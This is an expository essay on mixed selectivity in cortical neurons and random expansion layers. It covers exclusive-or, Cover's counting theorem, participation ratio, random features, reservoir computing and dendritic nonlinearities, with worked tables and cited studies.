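# Random expansion and mixed selectivity as a computational resource

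## What mixed selectivity is, and what is in dispute

Neurons with mixed selectivity respond to more than one variable, such as the picture an animal sees and the rule it is currently using to respond to pictures. Such neurons make up much of the cortex outside the areas closest to sensory input and motor output, and many of them respond to combinations of variables that are hard to describe simply. Random wiring is enough to produce them. In a random expansion, a few inputs project to many nonlinear units through randomly drawn weights, so the units respond to various mixtures of the inputs.

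The idea is older than most of the evidence for it in brains. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning network whose original version had a middle layer with random connections to the input. The mixed responses in that layer allowed a simple output unit to separate classes of input that it could not otherwise have separated. Neuroscientists had good reason to look for more specialized cells, because David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the primary visual cortex that responded to single features. For some time, most theories of the cortex assumed cells of that sort. When it was suggested that one neuron might do several things, someone at a major meeting accused one of the 2024 paper's authors of turning the cortex into porridge. Opinion has shifted a good deal since then, partly because of recordings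 from monkey prefrontal cortex published in 2013.

Researchers now largely agree that mixed responses can be useful to the neurons receiving them, but they still disagree about what, if anything, a single mixed-selective neuron represents.

### Three kinds of selectivity

Suppose an animal sees one of two stimuli, A or B, in one of two contexts, 1 or 2, which makes four conditions. The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for five neurons.

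| Neuron | A in context 1 | B in context 1 | A in context 2 | B in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (stimulus) | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Pure (context) | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Nonlinear mixed (conjunction) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Nonlinear mixed (crossed) | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

A neuron has pure selectivity if its response depends on only one task variable. It has linear mixed selectivity if its response is a weighted sum of responses to several variables. The linear neuron in the table starts from 5 spikes and adds 10 for stimulus B and 5 for context 2, which gives every value in its row. Tye and colleagues give the everyday example of a neuron that responds both to written praise in an email and to spoken praise. A neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables in a way that no sum of single-variable responses predicts.

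There is a simple test for the difference. Write *r* for the firing rate. If the responses add up, then switching from A to B must change the rate by the same amount in both contexts:

*r*(B,1) − *r*(A,1) = *r*(B,2) − *r*(A,2)

For the linear neuron both sides equal 10. For the conjunction neuron the left side is 0 and the right side is 20. For the crossed neuron the two sides are 10 and −10, so the context reverses the effect of the stimulus. Its average rate is 10 for both A and B and in both contexts, so an experimenter who tests one variable at a time will find no selectivity in it.

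With real, noisy recordings, the same comparison requires a statistical test. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* equates nonlinear mixed selectivity with a significant interaction effect in an analysis of variance, the standard test of whether the effect of one factor depends on another. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* applied this test to neurons that carried both reward and spatial information and found little sign of an interaction, so most of the mixing there was linear.

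Some authors use these terms more loosely. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, use "mixed selectivity" as shorthand for the nonlinear kind. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) uses "non-linear mixed selectivity" for tuning to multiple parameters in general, which would include the linear neuron in the table.

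A more serious complication is that the classification depends on the experimenter's choice of variables. If the experimenter calls "A in context 1" and "B in context 2" matches, and the other two conditions mismatches, the crossed neuron fires at 5 for every match and 15 for every mismatch. It is now a pure neuron for the variable "match", although its firing has not changed. Vaccari and colleagues similarly note that researchers may call a neuron pure or mixed depending on whether the parts of a complex variable seem to belong together, as the two coordinates of a position do. They add that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed ones that nobody has tested with enough variables.

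Some neurons in the human hippocampus respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston. Vaccari and colleagues cite the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" as a rare case of high selectivity for a single feature. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes it as a familiar case of nonlinear mixing, because the cell responds to a conjunction of features and to none of them alone. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they start from different lists of variables. Any claim about what a neuron is selective for depends on which variables are considered.

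### What a linear readout can do, and what a decoder shows

The usefulness of these neurons depends on what comes after them. A linear readout is a downstream unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and may compare the sum with a threshold. With input rates *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and a threshold θ, it fires when

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ > θ

A linear readout is deliberately simple. Tye and colleagues point out that biological neurons are complex enough to perform one, so a single neuron could in principle extract in one step anything that a linear readout can.

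A readout can respond to B whatever the context using only the pure stimulus neuron, with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 10. Now suppose that the context reverses the meaning of the stimulus, so that the readout should fire for B in context 1 and for A in context 2, and otherwise stay silent. A readout of pure and linear mixed neurons cannot do this, whatever the weights. Each neuron's response is a stimulus term plus a context term, so any weighted sum of the responses has the same form. The totals for the two "fire" conditions must therefore have the same sum as the totals for the two "silent" conditions. If both "fire" totals exceed the threshold θ, their sum exceeds 2θ, so at least one "silent" total must also exceed θ.

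Add the conjunction neuron and the difficulty disappears. Give the two pure neurons weights of 1 and the conjunction neuron a weight of −1. The totals across the table's four columns are then 5, 15, 15 and 5, and a threshold of 10 does the job. (They are also exactly the rates of the crossed neuron.)

Together, the firing rates of the two pure neurons identified the condition without error, but not in a format that a weighted sum could use. The 2015 review *Neural population coding* similarly notes that extracting information from populations of linearly mixed neurons may require complex nonlinear operations, whereas simple linear decoding can extract it when the mixing is nonlinear and varied.

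"Decoding" can refer to what a downstream neuron does or to an experimenter's analysis. An experimenter records many neurons over many trials, labels each trial with the stimulus that appeared, fits weights that predict the label from the activity, and tests the predictions on trials left out of the fitting. If a linear decoder succeeds, the recorded activity contains the information, and a readout neuron with suitable connections could extract it. This does not show that any neuron in the brain has such connections. A real downstream cell receives input from only some neurons and does not have the experimenter's labels to fit.

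A variable may be decodable even if the circuit does not use it. Vaccari and colleagues describe an experiment by Meister and colleagues in which macaques judged the direction of moving dots and then looked towards a target. Single neurons in a parietal area that helps control eye movements mixed information relevant to the judgement with irrelevant information about whether the target was visible in the part of the visual field the neuron responds to. An experimenter might well decode the irrelevant information from such recordings, but that would not show that the monkey's brain used it.

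### Vehicle, content and the job description challenge

Philosophers who write about representation distinguish the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. On a road map, the vehicle is a pattern of ink and the content is a layout of roads. For the neurons in the table, the vehicle might be the firing rate of one cell or the pattern of rates across all five, and the content might be "stimulus B in context 2".

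Pairing vehicles with contents in this way assumes that something is being represented. William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks researchers make this assumption far too often. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, he kept asking people who built artificial neural networks, then known as connectionist models, how the networks' internal nodes functioned as representations. They usually shrugged and answered, "what else could they be doing?"

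In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) poses the job description challenge to any theory that posits internal representations. A proponent must explain what a state does in the system that makes it a representation and not merely a cause. Ramsey illustrates this requirement in the opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, with a biologist who claims that some structure in an organism is a pump. Asked how it pumps, the biologist can say only that it absorbs a certain chemical. A pump moves material from one place to another, so the biologist has described something more like a sponge.

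Explaining where a representation's content comes from does not explain what makes it function as a representation. A compass needle, for example, has its content because its position depends on magnetic north, but it functions as a representation because somebody consults it to find out which way to go. A person could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that anyone used the compass for navigation. There is nobody inside a brain to consult its representations, so the theory has to find a mechanical equivalent of consulting them. Ramsey believes that this is possible. In classical computational theories, which treat the mind as a manipulator of symbols, the symbols can serve as parts of an internal model, and the system uses the model in place of the thing modelled, much as a person uses a map.

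Ramsey's best-known complaint is about what he calls receptors, which neuroscientists more often call detectors. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* summarises the receptor notion as the idea that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. By this standard, edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in the frog and the mechanism with which a Venus flytrap senses its prey all count as representing something. Ramsey thinks the standard is far too easy to meet, because a state that only responds reliably to something and passes on an effect is a relay, not a representation. Ward's *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026) illustrates the complaint with the immune system, which reacts consistently to infections although nobody would say that its role is to represent them.

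Not everyone accepts this. Ward notes that Rupert, another philosopher, denies that a scientific notion of representation has to match the everyday one, and counts detectors as genuine representations when they are embedded in a cognitive system. Several others think that Ramsey dismisses receptors too quickly. Akagi tries to defend the receptor notion by adding the condition that scientists ascribe such representations only to systems they regard as organisms. Philosophers also haven't agreed on an answer to the challenge itself. Most would say that a representation stands in for something else, but Ward finds no settled account of what standing in requires. One proposal is that the state must have the function of tracking the thing, while a much more demanding one is that the system must use the state as a surrogate when it reasons about the thing.

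### Where the disagreement lies

Mixed-selective neurons are a difficult case for all of this because they respond reliably, but often to things no one would have thought to name. There are at least three ways to describe what they do.

The most literal interpretation is that each neuron represents the combination that drives it. Neuroscientists often write as if this were true. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, speak of "conjunctive representations" in the activity of single neurons. On this view, the conjunction neuron in the table would represent "B in context 2". A neuron with a less tidy response profile would still carry content on its own, but that content would be more complicated, and perhaps take a long list of conditions to write down.

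Others locate the representation in the population. Vaccari and colleagues report that part of the field now treats ensembles of neurons as the real functional units, and single neurons as the components that do the computing. On this view, the pattern across many cells carries the representation, and each neuron adds a dimension along which the patterns for different conditions can differ. In mathematics, a basis is a set of functions from which others can be built by weighted sums. If single neurons have no assigned meaning and matter only through what a readout can build from them together, they form an unlabeled basis, and there is no answer to what the crossed neuron represents on its own.

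One could also drop the word "representation". Sprevak's review of Ramsey's book summarises its claim as follows: talk of representation adds no explanatory value to most current psychological theories, which could use causal relays and dispositions instead. Here, that would mean stating only which inputs drive the neuron, through what nonlinearity, and with what weight it acts on the cells downstream. Moving from the cell to the population does not by itself answer Ramsey, who is equally sceptical that a network's whole architecture represents what the network knows. He does not think this refutes the theories, most of which he says might still prove workable, and he considers it an open empirical question whether the brain uses representations in a given process. The answer could also differ between neurons, so one could accept that the conjunction cell represents something but doubt that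 the crossed one does.

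## How random wiring produces mixed selectivity and adds dimensions

A random expansion produces mixed selectivity in two steps. Each unit in the expansion layer computes a randomly weighted sum of its inputs, then passes the sum through a nonlinearity such as a threshold. The summing mixes the variables, and the nonlinearity adds dimensions that the inputs lack.

### The layer and its equations

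Let *x* stand for the firing rates of *n* inputs. The expansion layer has *m* units, usually many more than *n*, and *W* is a grid of random weights with one row per unit. Unit *i* computes the sum

*s*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *W*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

It then subtracts its threshold θᵢ and applies a nonlinear function *f*. In the simplest case *f* is 1 for a positive result and 0 otherwise, so the unit either fires or stays silent. For the whole layer at once,

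*h* = *f*(*Wx* − θ)

A linear readout then takes the weighted sum *w*·*h*. In the simplest models, learning changes only *w*, while *W* and θ keep their random starting values.

Without *f*, a readout connected to a million randomly wired units could compute only what it could compute with *n* direct connections to the inputs. Each unit would respond to a weighted sum of the inputs, which is linear mixed selectivity, and the readout would take a weighted sum of those sums. Grouping the terms by input reduces this to a single weighted sum of the inputs.

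The choice of nonlinearity also affects what a linear readout can compute. A unit that squares its weighted sum produces only products of pairs of inputs. A linear readout of such units can't detect whether an odd number of three inputs is on, however many units there are, because that depends on all three inputs together. Threshold units don't have this limit. For any finite set of distinct input patterns, almost any choice of weights gives each pattern a different weighted sum. A unit with those weights and a threshold between two neighboring sums fires for every pattern whose sum is above the threshold. With one unit for each gap between neighboring sums, the readout can adjust the change in its output at each threshold separately, so it can assign any output to any pattern. A large enough random layer will contain units close to these by chance, and other combinations of units usually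 make the same outputs possible in a much smaller layer.

### Exclusive-or with two inputs

Two binary inputs, *a* and *b*, are enough to show the effect. They make four conditions, and there are 16 ways to assign "fire" or "stay silent" to them. A readout with a weight for each input and a threshold can produce 14 of these. For example, with both weights at 1, a threshold of 0.5 makes the readout fire when at least one input is on, and a threshold of 1.5 makes it fire only when both are.

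The two missing ones are exclusive-or, which requires firing when exactly one input is on, and its negation. Like the rule that reversed with context, they fail because the two "fire" conditions always have the same combined total as the two "silent" conditions.

Animals face problems of this form. In the navigation task of *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the direction of the reward was the exclusive-or of a sample cue and a test cue, so a linear decoder could not extract it from cells that each encoded only one cue. The paper adds that the brain may be capable of nonlinear decoding, in which case a later network could combine their signals, though it would still need a nonlinear step to do so.

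The readout can compute exclusive-or if it has one more input, a unit *h* that fires only when *a* and *b* are both on. The sum *a* + *b* − 2*h* then equals exclusive-or. A unit *k* that fires only when *a* is on and *b* is off works equally well instead of *h*, with different readout weights.

| *a* | *b* | *h* | *a* + *b* − 2*h* | *k* | *b* − *a* + 2*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
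| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is not a peculiarity of *h* and *k*. The following formula, with suitable constants, fits any unit's responses to the four conditions:

*u* = *c* + α*a* + β*b* + *I*·*ab*

*I* is the interaction, the part of the response that no sum of single-variable responses can reproduce. A readout can cancel the first three terms using its threshold and its connections to *a* and *b*. If *I* is not zero, the remainder is a multiple of *h*, because *h* = *ab*. Any nonlinear mixed unit can therefore replace any other in this example, provided noise does not swamp the interaction.

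Suppose a threshold unit receives two inputs, each −1 or +1, and draws its two weights and its threshold independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. If the threshold's magnitude exceeds the combined magnitudes of the two weights, which happens about 22% of the time, the unit responds identically in all four conditions. If one weight's magnitude exceeds the combined magnitudes of the other weight and the threshold (about 43%), the unit follows a single input and has pure selectivity. Otherwise (about 35%), it fires in exactly one or exactly three conditions and has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Only about one in 75 groups of ten such units will lack a unit with nonlinear mixed selectivity.

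The random thresholds are essential. If every threshold were zero, the larger of each unit's two weights would always determine its response, so every unit would be purely selective and a layer of any size would fail at exclusive-or.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) describe the same change geometrically. Each condition is a point, with one axis for each neuron's firing rate. With only *a* and *b*, the four points are the corners of a square. The two exclusive-or conditions are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A third neuron with a nonlinear response lifts one corner out of the square's plane, which turns the square into a tetrahedron. A plane can then separate any one or two corners from the rest.

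### Counting what a readout can separate

For larger numbers of conditions, the standard result is from Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. Suppose that *p* conditions produce *p* points in a space of *d* dimensions. There are 2ᵖ ways to divide them into two classes. In the notation of Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, with *d* for the number of dimensions, the number that a linear readout can produce is

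*C*(*p*, *d*) = 2 × [ (*p*−1 choose 0) + (*p*−1 choose 1) + … + (*p*−1 choose *d*−1) ]

The formula applies to a readout with a threshold of zero. An adjustable threshold works like a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so it counts as one more dimension. The inputs *a* and *b* with a threshold therefore have *d* = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Adding *h* raises *d* to 4 and the total to 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

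The proof adds the points one at a time. Take any division of the first *p* points that a flat cut can produce, and then add a new point. If some cut that produces this division can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt will put the point on either side, so one division becomes two. If no such cut exists, the new point has to go on one particular side. Forcing a cut to pass through a given point costs it one dimension of freedom, so the number of divisions that double is *C*(*p*, *d* − 1). This gives

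*C*(*p* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*p*, *d*) + *C*(*p*, *d* − 1)

and since a single point always has two possible classes, the full formula follows. The underlying geometry is much older. Cover and Efron credit Steiner with proving the theorem behind it for two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli with extending it to any number.

The formula requires the points to be in general position, which means that every set of *d* or fewer of them is linearly independent. Neural data can easily break this condition, so *d* should be the number of independent directions in the activity patterns rather than the number of neurons. For example, if 100 linear mixed neurons respond to the four combinations of *a* and *b*, their activity patterns still have only the three dimensions that *a*, *b* and the threshold provide. Setting *d* to 3 gives the correct answer of 14 possible classifications, while setting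 it to 100 wrongly gives all 16.

Regular task designs cause a milder failure. Three on-off inputs produce eight conditions, the corners of a cube, and *d* is 4 when a threshold is included. The formula gives 128 of the 256 possible classifications, but the true number is 104 because the corners are not in general position. The four corners of each face, for example, lie in one plane. For such points, the formula gives an upper limit.

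An earlier technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), describes a device that resembles an expansion layer with a readout. The device applies *d* fixed "measurement functions", which may be nonlinear, to each pattern and then takes a weighted sum of the results. The same count applies as long as the measured patterns are in general position. Cover's examples were orderly functions, such as those that let a readout separate patterns with spheres and quadratic surfaces in the original input space, but the theorem also allows random threshold units.

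With 20 conditions, and so 1,048,576 possible classifications, the formula gives the following.

| Dimensions, including the threshold | Share of classifications a linear readout can produce |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 15 | 99% |
| 20 | 100% |

The halfway point always falls at *p* = 2*d*. If patterns arrive one at a time, each with a randomly assigned class, the number the readout can classify correctly before it first fails has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get *d* heads, which averages 2*d*. Cover therefore defined the capacity of a linear threshold unit as two patterns per adjustable weight.

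*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes the benefit more simply, as exponential growth in the number of possible classifications with dimensionality. This is a fair approximation when there are far more conditions than dimensions, although each added dimension multiplies the number by less than the one before. For 20 conditions, going from one dimension to two multiplies the number by 20, while going from four to five multiplies it by a little over 4.

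### The participation ratio

Cover's count treats a dimension as either present or absent. If a population's activity patterns differ by a tenth of a spike per second along some direction, that direction counts as much as any other, although no real readout could rely on it. The participation ratio is a measure of dimensionality that takes the sizes into account. It starts from the covariance matrix of the activity across conditions, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variance along the population's independent directions. Then

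PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the variance is spread equally over *d* directions, the ratio is *d*. If nearly all of it lies along one direction, the ratio is close to 1, no matter how many other directions share the rest.

For small populations responding to the four combinations of *a* and *b*, the two measures of dimensionality can give quite different results. The directions in this table do not include the readout's threshold.

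| Population | Independent directions | Participation ratio | Classifications out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 2 | 2.00 | 14 |
| *a*, *b*, and a linear unit *a* + *b* | 2 | 1.60 | 14 |
| *a*, *b*, *h* | 3 | 2.12 | 16 |
| *a*, *b*, *k* | 3 | 2.12 | 16 |
| *a*, *b*, and an exclusive-or unit | 3 | 3.00 | 16 |

Adding the linear unit lowers the participation ratio, because it adds variance along a direction that *a* and *b* already covered. The units *h* and *k* add a full third dimension by Cover's count but raise the ratio only slightly, since most of their activity is predictable from *a* and *b*. The exclusive-or unit is uncorrelated with both inputs, so all of its variance lies along the new direction.

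A high participation ratio does not guarantee that a network can compute well. *Passing the Message* simulated signals travelling through a chain of network modules and compared the modules' effective dimensionality (the general term for measures like the participation ratio) with their ability to support nonlinear computations. The two were related only in the very first modules. The participation ratio measures how widely activity spreads, even if it spreads in directions that are useless for the task.

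### Different weights, same similarities

Two animals with the same kind of random layer will have different weights, and no unit in one needs to have a counterpart in the other. Their readouts may still learn almost identically if the layers are large. Many simple learning rules build up the readout's weights by adding and subtracting the activity patterns that occurred during training. With such a rule, the response to a new input depends only on how much its pattern overlaps with each training pattern:

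*w*·*h*(*x*) = *c*₁ *h*(*x*₁)·*h*(*x*) + *c*₂ *h*(*x*₂)·*h*(*x*) + …

The products *h*(*x*₁)·*h*(*x*) measure similarity between patterns, and each is a sum over all the units in the layer. If weights are drawn independently for each unit, the average contribution per unit converges as the layer grows, just as the average of many dice rolls does. The limit is a fixed function of the two inputs, called a kernel, and does not depend on the particular weights drawn.

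Machine learning researchers have used this for speed. A kernel machine classifies a new example by its similarity to stored training examples, which becomes very slow when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), trained a linear readout on random features instead of computing the exact similarities. In one of their two methods, each feature is the input projected onto a random direction and passed through a sinusoid. For any fixed pair of inputs and *D* random directions, the probability that the approximate similarity is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−*D*ε²/2). With 1,000 directions, the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 1.3%. They also proved a bound that covers all pairs of inputs in a bounded region at once.

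The method worked well in practice, but not with every kind of feature on every task. On a classification task with 32,000 examples, 500 sinusoidal features gave an error of 14.9% after 9 seconds of computation, while an exact kernel machine took 7 minutes to reach 15.1%. On another task, with 522,000 examples, 5,000 sinusoidal features gave an error of 11.6%, but the exact method reached 2.2% in 44 hours. The method's other kind of feature, which divides the input space with randomly placed grids, matched the 2.2% in 25 minutes. Rahimi and Recht explain that sinusoids suit tasks that require smooth interpolation, and grids suit tasks closer to memorisation.

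In a large layer, the distribution the weights are drawn from matters much more than their individual values. With sinusoidal features, for example, Gaussian weights produce a different kernel from Cauchy weights, which include many more extreme values. Development or evolution could in principle change which functions a readout can learn easily by changing the statistics of the wiring, without specifying any single connection.

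The averaging argument in Rahimi and Recht's proofs for sinusoids and grids also applies to threshold units. Consider the layer in which each unit's two weights and threshold are drawn from one bell curve. As this layer grows, the fraction of units that respond identically to two conditions approaches about 61% if the conditions differ in one input and about 39% if they differ in both. Any other layer drawn in the same way approaches the same percentages. The participation ratio across the four conditions also levels off, at about 2.5 out of a possible 3, so adding more units of this kind will not raise it further.

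### Random units in a network that follows rules

Rosenblatt's perceptron already had most of these ingredients. He called the units in its middle layer association units. Each received excitatory and inhibitory connections from randomly chosen points on an artificial retina and fired if the sum of its inputs reached a threshold. Training changed only the connections from the association units to the output.

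Random units are practical in such a design because the output unit can reliably learn from them. By the perceptron convergence theorem, the standard training procedure finds correct weights in a finite number of steps if they exist. This still holds when the output unit receives nonlinear functions of the input instead of the input itself, an observation Cover credits to Koford. People now often use "perceptron" to mean only the trainable output unit, which cannot compute exclusive-or on its own.

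Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010), in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*, applied the idea to the monkey prefrontal cortex, where neurons respond to diverse combinations of task events. Their model uses attractors to store the rule in force. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences*, define an attractor as a network state into which all neighbouring states flow. The network returns to this state after a small disturbance, so the state can outlast the event that caused it.

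Switching between attractors poses an exclusive-or problem. If a neuron fires under rule 1 and is silent under rule 2, a cue to switch rules should silence it under rule 1 and make it fire under rule 2. Without the cue, its activity should stay the same. The neuron must therefore fire only under rule 1 without the cue or under rule 2 with it. No weighted sum of "which rule" and "cue or no cue" can produce this pattern, so the network needs neurons that respond to combinations of the two.

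Rigotti and colleagues obtained neurons with mixed selectivity by adding units with random connections to both the recurrent network and the sensory inputs. On average, the network needed only about three times as many random neurons as a purpose-built design. The number needed grew in proportion to the number of events and rule states, even though the number of possible combinations grows as their product. This proportional growth requires a high coding level, meaning that each neuron responds to a large share of events.

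The factor of three suggests that random wiring need not be very wasteful, but it applies to tasks in which current events combine with internal states. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* considers codes in which each neuron responds to a particular combination of many features, and concludes that randomly constructed networks would need many more neurons than necessary to produce a full set of such responses.

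### Recurrent networks

In a recurrent network the units also connect to one another, which lets them mix present inputs with past ones. Reservoir computing is the engineering form of this idea. In the notation used above, with random input weights *U* and random recurrent weights *R*, the activity at time *t* is

*h*(*t*) = (1 − α) *h*(*t* − 1) + α tanh(*Ux*(*t*) + *Rh*(*t* − 1))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and α controls how quickly the activity changes. A user runs the input signal through the network, collects the activity at every step, and finds the readout's weights by linear regression. *U* and *R* never change.

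Suppose the task is to report whether the current input differs from the previous one, which is exclusive-or across time. The previous input has left a trace in *h*(*t* − 1), and the tanh function combines that trace nonlinearly with the current input. If the units were linear, their activity would be a weighted sum of present and past inputs. A linear readout would then be another weighted sum, which cannot compute exclusive-or. Tanh gives opposite outputs for opposite sums, and a constant bias input can also help by breaking this symmetry, much as random thresholds do.

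*A Survey on Reservoir Computing and Its Interdisciplinary Applications* (Zhang and Vargas, 2023) traces the first prototype of reservoir computing to Dominey's 1995 model of how the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia control eye movements. Dominey left the recurrent connections fixed because modifying them took too much computation. Jaeger's echo state networks and Maass and colleagues' liquid state machines, which use spiking neurons, followed independently in the early 2000s.

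A reservoir is useful only if the effects of its starting state fade, so that its activity reflects the recent input. Many users try to ensure this by scaling *R* so that its largest eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude, but Zhang and Vargas report a proof that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. They also note that fixed random weights can limit performance, and that enlarging a reservoir beyond a certain size improves performance little.

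Biological networks face another difficulty because a cortical neuron may receive input from thousands of others. When it adds up that many randomly chosen inputs, most of the differences between stimuli average out. With *K* inputs, the variation between stimuli is roughly √*K* times smaller than the mean, or about 3% of the mean for 1,000 inputs. A neuron with an ordinary threshold would therefore respond to nearly every stimulus or to almost none.

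Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, showed that strong synapses and inhibition can solve this without specialised wiring. They simulated randomly connected excitatory and inhibitory spiking neurons, driven by random projections from an input layer. Strong synapses amplify the total input, including the small differences between stimuli. Recurrent inhibition then cancels most of the mean input (the balanced state), leaving differences large enough to determine whether a neuron fires.

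Selectivity here runs from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to all stimuli, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. Excitatory neurons averaged 0.68 and inhibitory neurons 0.56. The input neurons were already selective, at about 0.75, so the network mostly preserved selectivity that would otherwise have been lost. The experiment shows that random wiring can support strongly differing responses even when each neuron has a great many inputs. It does not directly show nonlinear mixed selectivity, because the stimuli were random activity patterns rather than combinations of task variables.

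In the simulation, excitatory neurons that preferred similar stimuli were slightly more likely to be connected to each other, although the rule that generated the network ignored preferences. By chance, some neurons receive more input from cells that favour a particular stimulus, and this helps to determine what they prefer. A slight bias of this kind is therefore not enough to infer that the wiring was designed. With realistic numbers of synapses, the excess among recurrent excitatory connections was only a few per cent, so a much larger excess in a real brain would need another explanation.

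### Nonlinear dendrites

The models described so far apply one nonlinearity to each neuron's total input. Real neurons receive their inputs along branching dendrites, and several inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can trigger a larger local response than the same inputs spread out. If random wiring brings suitable inputs together, a short stretch of dendrite can act like a unit of the expansion layer, and a single neuron can contain many such units.

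Somashekar and Bhalla (2025), in *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, estimated how often this should happen. Their model has several ensembles, groups of neurons that are active together, which connect at random to a downstream population. If each ensemble has *N* neurons, each neuron connects to a given target with probability *p*, and the target's dendrites have a total length *L*, then a zone of length *Z* receives on average

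ν = *pNZ*/*L*

connections from one ensemble. The chance of at least one connection is 1 − e^(−ν), and the chance of at least one from each of *M* ensembles is that number to the power *M*.

For electrical mechanisms in a hippocampal neuron, they use a connection probability of 5%, ensembles of 100 neurons, zones of 50 micrometres and about 10 millimetres of dendrite. A zone therefore receives an average of 0.025 connections from each ensemble (ν = 0.025). The probability that a given zone receives input from all of three ensembles is about 15 in a million. But each neuron has 200 such zones end to end, so about 300 cells in a population of 100,000 would have at least one suitable zone. With four ensembles, the number falls to about seven. Counting overlapping zones would raise both figures.

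Somashekar and Bhalla found that groups of three to four inputs were likely in four of the six combinations of brain area and dendritic mechanism they considered. Groups of up to seven were likely only for electrical mechanisms in the cortex, where connections are denser. Random wiring can therefore bring together inputs from a few ensembles, but the probability falls steeply with each additional ensemble.

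A neuron with the right connections may still not be selective, because it adds up activity from its whole dendritic tree and the response of one zone can disappear among the rest. In simulations based on the hippocampal electrical case, neurons with four or more grouped ensemble inputs were almost indistinguishable from other neurons when the dendritic nonlinearity was weak. When it was strong, these neurons stood out, as long as background activity was low.

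Even then, a neuron's simulated response to a single pattern of ensemble activity did not reveal whether it had inputs from every ensemble. Neurons with several inputs from some ensembles and none from others were much more common, and they responded in much the same way. An experimenter who saw one of these cells fire when ensembles A, B, C and D were active together might call it a detector of that combination, even if it had no input from D.

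## The costs of random mixing in noise, neurons and generalisation

A random expansion separates any two inputs that differ, even when the difference is only noise. If an animal smells the same fruit twice, a few of its sensory neurons will probably respond differently the second time. A readout should ignore that difference, but the expansion enlarges it along with the differences between fruits.

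### Noise and the coding level

A unit changes its response when noise carries its weighted sum across the threshold, and it doesn't take much noise to do this. Suppose that every input is −1 or +1 and that the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero. Flipping a fraction *d* of the inputs typically changes a unit's sum by 2√*d* times the sum's usual size. A flip of just 1% of the inputs therefore changes the sum by about 20%. With a threshold of zero, about half the units fire for any given input, and the fraction that switch between firing and silence is

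arccos(1 − 2*d*)/π

or 6.4% when 1% of the inputs flip.

The threshold also sets the coding level, the fraction of conditions to which a unit responds. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied how the coding level affects a linear readout in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*. In their model, a random expansion layer of threshold units receives two sources of information, such as a stimulus and a context. The readout has to respond differently to similar combinations (discrimination) but consistently to noisy versions of the same combination (generalisation). Sparse codes favour discrimination and dense codes favour generalisation, so the best coding level depends on the task, but it was close to 10% in all the realistic situations they analysed.

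The table shows the trade-off for a very large layer with two equally large sources. A distance of 0 means two activity patterns are identical, and 1 means they differ as much as unrelated patterns. The noisy copy has 5% of its inputs flipped.

| Layer | Distance to a noisy copy | Distance to a combination that shares one source | Share of variation due to nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0% |
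| Expansion, coding level 50% | 0.29 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Expansion, coding level 10% | 0.35 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Expansion, coding level 1% | 0.46 | 0.88 | 76% |

A sparser layer makes the responses to "A in context 1" and "A in context 2" more distinct. More of its activity also comes from nonlinear mixing, which a readout needs to compute exclusive-or. But sparseness also pushes the response to a noisy copy of an input further from the response to the original. When the threshold is high, most active units are only just above it, so a small disturbance silences many of them.

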